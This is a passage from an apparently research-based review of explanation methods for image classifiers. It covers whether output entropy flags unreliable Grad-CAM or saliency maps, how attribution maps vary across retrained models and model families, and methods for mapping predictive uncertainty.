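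Recalibrating the detector with labelled X-rays from each hospital didn't improve the detection of false alarms either. It did improve the detection of missed findings at Stanford, by 3 points for DenseNet-121 and 5 for the transformer. A hospital with enough labelled X-rays to do this could probably gain more by using them to adjust the thresholds for each finding.

The confidence score is the distance, in logits, between the network's probability for a finding and the threshold for flagging it. It is closely related to entropy, which for a yes-or-no output is highest at a probability of 0.5. If the threshold is also 0.5, ranking decisions from most to least confident gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest entropy. With a threshold of 0.3, the orders can differ, since a probability of 0.31 is a borderline decision and 0.5 is a fairly clear flag, even though 0.5 has the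 higher entropy.

Among flagged findings, confidence and enrichment were nearly independent, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.15. This is the study's most direct evidence on the question, and it suggests that confidence hardly tracks how plausible a map is. Chapagai and colleagues offer a good explanation for DenseNet-121. The network's design means that the values in a Grad-CAM map, before the negative ones are removed, add up to the class score apart from a constant. The map therefore shows where the evidence lies, while confidence reflects how much there is. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for a disease, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct flag.

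Enrichment is a crude measure, because a map that highlights the wrong lung scores as well as one that highlights the tumour. Chapagai and colleagues also checked whether the highest point of each map lay inside outlines drawn by radiologists. It did for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% when other radiologists marked a point. They didn't test whether this more precise measure reveals mistakes, or run deletion or insertion tests, so their results are more about how plausible the maps are than how faithful they are. The study used images from new hospitals, but the networks had already learned every finding it tested, so it doesn't cover new diseases.

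### Maps of objects the network never learned

The closest evidence on unknown classes comes from Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*. They explained a bird-species classifier's predictions for familiar birds, a second bird collection, distorted pictures of familiar birds, and 50 CIFAR-100 classes that contain no animals, with a sweet pepper among the examples.

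They explain a prediction by dividing the picture into regions and picking out a small set that matters most to it. The table compares their method of choosing the regions with an existing one.

| Test images | Insertion, existing method | Deletion, existing method | Insertion, new method | Deletion, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar birds | 0.725 | 0.027 | 0.737 | 0.027 |
| Second bird collection | 0.523 | 0.017 | 0.556 | 0.016 |
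| Distorted familiar birds | 0.368 | 0.018 | 0.380 | 0.017 |
| Objects other than animals | 0.311 | 0.026 | 0.349 | 0.026 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that existing explanations become much less reliable on unfamiliar images. The existing method's insertion score fell by 57% from familiar birds to other objects, which seems to support this. But its deletion score also fell, by 6%, and a lower deletion score is supposed to mean a more faithful map. On the second bird collection, insertion fell by 28% and deletion by 38%.

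Lower confidence would reduce both the insertion and deletion scores, as in the example with four parts. But it should reduce them by similar proportions, and on the non-animal objects insertion fell far more than deletion, so lower confidence can't easily explain the whole pattern. The maps may really have become worse for those objects, or the deletion score may have been too close to zero to fall much further. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the network's starting probability for each image.

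The new method uses a measure of uncertainty to choose regions. It adds random noise to the network's weights, measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each layer, and compares the result with what is typical of the training images. Regions that lead to unusual sensitivity are less likely to be chosen. This raised insertion by 12% on the non-animal objects and didn't change deletion, so some kinds of uncertainty may help to build better maps. However, Gupta and colleagues deliberately avoided using the softmax output in this measure, and they didn't test whether entropy can be used to identify the images with bad maps.

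The paper also describes the new maps as focusing on "semantically relevant features". That description makes sense for a photograph of a known bird but not for one of a pepper, where a high insertion score means that the chosen pieces of pepper are enough to make the network predict a bird class.

The distorted birds all belong to known species, but their insertion scores were almost as low as those of the non-animal objects. A drop in insertion therefore does not necessarily mean that an image is from an unknown class.

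### What an entropy warning is worth

Entropy is a better indicator of whether the classifier's answer is reliable than of whether its explanation map is. In the X-ray study, a confidence score closely related to entropy was the best single sign of a false alarm in nearly every test, though a modest one. The score had almost no relation to whether the map looked anatomically sensible. In the waveform study, entropy responded to the wrong frequencies but much less to real recordings, for which the explanations became unstable.

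Entropy can still spare users some meaningless explanations of unknown-class images, because it detects many of these images, whose labels must be wrong. A program could withhold the map when entropy is high, or present it only as a description of the network's behaviour. But it would still miss many unknown-class images. In the wildlife example, a threshold that accepts 95% of known images missed about half of the unknown animals. Users would see each missed animal labelled as a known species, with a map that could pass every test of faithfulness.

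The case for using entropy in this way is fairly strong because it relies only on the well-tested link between entropy and unknown classes and the fact that any known-class label for an image from an unknown class is wrong. The claim that entropy reveals unfaithful or unstable maps of unknown objects has far less support. The bird experiment measured faithfulness on unknown objects but did not measure entropy, and the waveform and X-ray studies measured uncertainty, but only on known classes.

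## Does agreement between models make an explanation more reliable?

Agreement between models makes an explanation more reliable only in that it suggests the attribution map doesn't depend on which of several similar models was trained. It doesn't show that the map is faithful or that the prediction is right, because models can share a mistake and some explanation methods give similar maps for any model. The available measurements also come from known classes, and some use tabular data instead of images.

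### The same answer for different reasons

Equally accurate models can base the same prediction on different evidence. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) gives an example from data on criminal defendants. Two models rated the same defendant as high-risk, but one model's explanation gave the most weight to prior convictions (38%) and the other's to age (42%). Researchers call the existence of many equally good models for one task the Rashomon effect.

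Two image networks could both label a photograph "beagle", one because of the ears and the other because of the coat. We can measure how much their attribution maps agree in the same way as neighbourhood agreement, by calculating the share of the k highest-ranked pixels or patches that the two maps have in common.

Suppose each map divides the photograph into 20 patches and we keep the top five. If one network's top patches are 2, 3, 7, 8 and 12, and the other's are 3, 7, 8, 13 and 14, they share three, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. Two random choices of five patches would have an average overlap of 0.25, because the overlap expected by chance always equals the fraction of patches we keep, here 5/20.

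Real maps from two networks can overlap more than chance would predict even when the networks respond to different things. This happens, for example, when both networks' maps mostly highlight the middle of every picture.

### Retraining with a different random seed

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much maps change when only the randomness of training changes. They trained 30 ResNet-18 networks on ten ImageNet classes, all with an accuracy between 87% and 89%, and explained the same images with each. They treated the average of the 30 maps as the signal and the spread of individual maps around it as noise:

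signal-to-noise ratio = |μ| / |σ|

Here μ is the average map and σ is the map of per-pixel standard deviations. The bars denote the length of each map treated as a vector.

The ratio also gives an estimate of how similar two networks' maps should be. If the ratio is s, the cosine similarity of the maps should be about s² / (1 + s²), where a similarity of 1 means that the maps are proportional. The table shows this estimate alongside Woerl and colleagues' measurements. SHAP scores each part of the input by how much it adds to the prediction in different combinations with other parts. The input gradient measures how much the class's logit changes when a pixel changes slightly.

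| Explanation method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Estimated similarity of two maps | Ratio after averaging 30 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 | 2.1 |
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 | 3.2 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 | 5.5 |
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 2.36 | 0.85 | 12.9 |

For input gradients, the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. In one hand-picked example, a photograph of a golf ball, a single network's map highlighted an area that had almost no overlap with the average map. Grad-CAM was the only method whose signal was larger than its noise.

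Part of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from the measure. Standard Grad-CAM maps have no negative values, so they can't cancel out when averaged. Maps of random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of 1.7. However, a second measure, which compares the maps' visual structure, ranked the methods similarly, so the advantage is probably real.

In a separate test, starting every network from the same weights raised the ratio for input gradients from 0.69 to only 0.83. The remaining noise came from other random choices, such as the order of the training images.

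Woerl and colleagues also found no link between the quality of a network's softmax prediction for an image and the noise in its maps. This comes close to testing whether output entropy predicts agreement between maps, though all the images showed known classes. The result is consistent with the weak relation between confidence and maps in the X-ray study.

### What averaging removes

Averaging the maps of n independently trained networks reduces the random noise by a factor of √n. The signal-to-noise ratio grows by a factor of about 5.5 with 30 networks and about seven with 50, which is enough to bring the ratio above 1 for every method in the study. But the average keeps anything that all the networks share, including the effects of their design and of biases in their training images.

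An averaged map shows what networks trained in this way usually rely on. A scientist needs this when using classifiers to learn which features of a tissue sample predict a disease, but a user who wants to know why one network made a mistake needs that network's own map. If that network relied on a few pixels that the others don't use, as in Carter and colleagues' experiments, averaging could remove the correct explanation along with the noise.

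The two questions are the same if the deployed system is the ensemble. When a system averages its members' logits, the gradient of the average logit equals the average of the members' gradients, so the averaged map is the system's own input-gradient map.

### One hundred networks for each source of randomness

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated three sources of randomness in training: the starting weights, the order of the images, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. For each source, they trained 100 small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and another 100 on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They also trained sets in which all three sources varied at once.

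The networks were about equally accurate but often disagreed on individual images. On CIFAR-10, where average accuracy was about 86%, at least two networks disagreed on the label for up to about half of the test images. On the clothing pictures, the share was usually below 20%. An image counted as a disagreement even if only one network, out of as many as 100, labeled it differently.

Apicella and colleagues then compared maps using the overlap measure above, keeping between 5% and 25% of the input values. They included only pairs of networks that gave an image the same label. Different starting weights generally led to less overlap than different image orders or dropout, but the gap was small on images. The trends were similar across the four explanation methods they tried.

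The overlap between maps on images also hardly changed when less accurate networks were included, up to three percentage points below the best. A developer therefore can't expect to make the maps agree more just by keeping the most accurate networks.

The comparison is between sources of randomness rather than individual images, so it doesn't show whether the maps overlap less on images where more networks disagree about the label. A user would need to know that to treat disagreement as a warning about the map. All the test images belonged to known classes.

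Apicella and colleagues recommend that developers who average maps also report how much the maps vary, or how often each pixel ranks among the highest. Suppose half of the networks highlight a beagle's ears and the other half its tail. The average map would highlight both, even though no single network did, and only a measure of variation would reveal this.

### Different families of models

Thackshanaramana asked whether explanations also depend on the family of model, such as decision trees, linear models or neural networks. The study used 24 tabular datasets, such as medical and financial records, each with two possible outcomes. Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models and one linear model on each dataset, and compared their SHAP scores on cases where all five predicted the same outcome.

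The measure of agreement was the rank correlation between two models' lists of feature scores. It was below 0.5 for 35% of the 93,510 comparisons. The average was 0.68 for two tree-based models and 0.42 for a tree-based model and a linear one. A smaller experiment added neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 7% |
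| Two tree-based models | 0.72 | 10% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 | 40% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 47% |
| Tree-based and neural | 0.51 | 49% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that model family is the main cause of disagreement. A tree can represent an interaction, such as education mattering more for people with long experience, but a linear model can't, so its explanations can't reflect one.

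The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than it looks. In a controlled test, two tree-based models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.37 for a tree-based model and a linear one. But the seed probably has no effect under the default settings of XGBoost, the software used, so the first figure may come from comparing two identical models.

The row for two neural networks is the most relevant to image classifiers. Their explanations disagreed almost as often as those of models from different families, which is consistent with the noise that Woerl and colleagues found. The experiment didn't compare different designs of image network, such as convolutional networks and vision transformers.

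### A reliability score for individual cases

Thackshanaramana also proposes a reliability score, R, for a single case. R is the average rank correlation between the explanations of every pair of models that make the same prediction. For example, if three models agree on a prediction and their explanations have pairwise correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, R is 0.6.

To test the score, Thackshanaramana calculated it from four of the five models and checked whether their explanations matched the fifth model's. They matched 89.2% of the time when R was above 0.7 and 34.1% of the time when R was below 0.5. The paper describes the lower figure as barely above chance. The score therefore seems to identify cases where training another model would give a similar explanation.

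These percentages probably overstate how well the score would work elsewhere. The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 came from the same datasets as the test, and the paper doesn't define exactly what counts as agreement with the fifth model. Four of the five models were tree-based, so when the test held out one of these, three of the other four were also tree-based.

The test also included no inputs from an unknown class. A preliminary check on handwritten digits found that 32% of comparisons had a correlation below 0.5, but it didn't test whether R could predict agreement with a new model. The score applies only when the models make the same prediction, which all five did for 68% of the tabular cases. It would not apply if one network labeled an apple "bird" and another labeled it "ship".

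A developer could calculate R for image maps, but would need new thresholds. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar scores, so two maps with broad highlights near the centre could have a high rank correlation even if one highlights a dog and the other highlights the cushion behind it.

### Stability depends on the explanation method

Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the method that produced them. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's explanation maps before and after the final stage of training. They used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times, so the changes in the maps didn't come from corrected mistakes.

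They made the maps with two relatives of Grad-CAM, called LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. Their main measure was the intersection over union of the highlighted areas, but they also calculated the correlation between the full maps:

| Network | Intersection over union, LayerCAM | Intersection over union, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
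| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |

InceptionV3 was the most stable network with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++, as measured by intersection over union. Elangovan and Ting therefore advise researchers to test at least two methods. They recommend DenseNet201 when explanations matter, because its score hardly changed between methods.

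Their own correlations make that recommendation doubtful. With both methods, ResNet50V2 had the lowest intersection over union but the highest correlation, so the ranking depends on the measure as well as the method. Intersection over union also tends to be higher for broad maps. Two random areas that each cover 80% of an image would score 0.67 on average.

The experiment compares two stages of one network, not two networks, and measures consistency instead of correctness. But the same caution should apply to agreement between models. If two networks' maps overlap with one method but not with another, a developer can't conclude that the networks rely on the same evidence without knowing which method is more faithful.

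### Agreement on a wrong explanation

Suppose several networks learned to recognize birds from photographs in which most of the birds sat on branches. They might all classify an apple on a branch as a bird, and their maps might all highlight the branch, correctly showing what led to the mistake. Averaging the maps of 50 such networks would make the highlight on the branch clearer, because averaging preserves what the maps have in common. None of these studies measures how often image networks share such a bias, but Singh and Pakrashi's test showed that shared mistakes occur.

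Maps can also agree because the explanation method's output does not depend on the model. Elangovan and Ting cite earlier evidence that the Guided Backpropagation method can act like an edge detector, which would give an overlap of 1 for any two networks. The randomisation test described earlier can reveal this. If maps from two trained networks overlap by 0.60, and maps from a trained and a randomised network overlap by 0.55, little of the agreement comes from what the networks learned.

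Disagreement isn't always a fault either. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that explanations should differ when models reach the same prediction in different ways. A method that makes all the maps look alike would hide a difference that a developer may need to see when choosing between models. Their work concerns tabular data, but the argument applies equally to images:

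| Evidence the two models use | Explanation method | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The same | Faithful | High |
| Different | Faithful | Low |
| The same or different | Ignores the model | High |
| The same | Very noisy | Low |

High overlap could come from the first or third row, and low overlap from the second or fourth. In every row, the prediction could be right or wrong.

Rawal and colleagues also describe how a developer could deliberately produce a false explanation. Methods such as LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial inputs. The developer could replace a discriminatory model with one that makes the same predictions for real people but behaves differently on artificial inputs, so that the explanation no longer shows the use of race or sex. Matching predictions therefore don't guarantee that an explanation is accurate.

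### Maps for different labels

When two models have different label sets, their maps usually explain different classes. For the photograph of a beagle in a kennel, a faithful map for "beagle" would highlight the dog, and a faithful map for "kennel" might highlight the fence. The two maps could have no overlap even if both models and both maps are correct.

Grouping the labels can give explanations of two models a common target, such as the total probability of "dog", but not when one model predicts "beagle" and the other predicts "kennel". Comparing the concepts each model has learned doesn't help either, because it doesn't explain individual predictions.

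Unknown classes cause a similar problem even when the label sets match. If one network classifies an apple as "bird" and the other classifies it as "ship", we could compute a map of "bird" for both. But the second network may give "bird" a probability of only 1%, so its map would explain a class that hardly affected its prediction.

### Mapping the entropy instead of the class

A possible way around different labels is to explain each model's uncertainty. Every softmax classifier has an output entropy, so we can ask of any model which parts of the image raise or lower it. A simple way is to cover one part at a time and record how the entropy changes. Here is an invented example for the beagle photograph:

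| | Entropy, breed model | Entropy, place model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 1.5 nats | 1.1 nats |
| Fence covered | 0.6 nats | 2.0 nats |
| Dog covered | 2.8 nats | 0.7 nats |

Covering the fence lowers the breed model's uncertainty, so the fence was adding to it. For the place model, it is the dog that adds uncertainty. Both maps now show which parts of the image add to a model's uncertainty, though they still highlight different parts.

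Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, developed a more precise method. It uses an image generator to find a similar picture that the classifier gives the same label with almost no uncertainty. It then changes that picture gradually into the original and credits each pixel with the entropy it adds or removes along the way. Because the entropy starts near zero, the pixel scores add up to approximately the entropy of the original image:

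H ≈ a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

where aᵢ is the score of pixel i.

The maps were tested by blurring the areas they marked as adding most to the uncertainty. For a classifier that detects smiles, blurring areas that held up to 10% of the picture's information removed 39% of the entropy, compared with 9% when a standard method, integrated gradients, chose the areas. The results depended heavily on the strength of the blur.

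Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, explain uncertainty without the image generator. They argue that ordinary class maps depend on a confident prediction and often fail to explain uncertain mistakes. Their method first divides the entropy among the classes. If the output is 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", the entropy is 0.33 nats, of which "cat" contributes 0.09 and "dog" 0.23. The method then passes these amounts back to the logits and from there to the pixels that influence each logit. In this example, it attributes most of the uncertainty to whatever in the picture looks like a dog.

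Wang and colleagues' method can also map the mutual information of an ensemble, which shows where the members' disagreement comes from. But if the models have different labels, only each model's own entropy is available.

The idea of comparing such models with entropy maps is inferred from these methods, and apparently no one has tested it. In the closest example, Perez and colleagues mapped the entropy of three classifiers on a photograph of a face, one each for smiles, arched eyebrows and bags under the eyes. They didn't measure how much the maps overlapped, and little overlap would be expected because the classifiers detect different features. A region that raised the entropy of several models with unrelated tasks would be more interesting, because it might contain an object that none of them had learned.

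A comparison of explanations from different models should use the same method for every model, since Perez and colleagues' scores can be negative while Wang and colleagues' are positive by design. It would also make sense to compare each pixel's rank instead of its score in nats, because the maximum entropy depends on the label set. Perez and colleagues' method is also harder to apply to an unknown object, because a generator trained only on known classes may not be able to produce a similar picture.

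Entropy maps are least useful for confident mistakes. If a ten-class model labels an apple "bird" with a probability of 99% and spreads the rest evenly, its entropy is only 0.08 nats. The map can show where that small amount of entropy comes from, but not why the model gave "bird" such a high probability.
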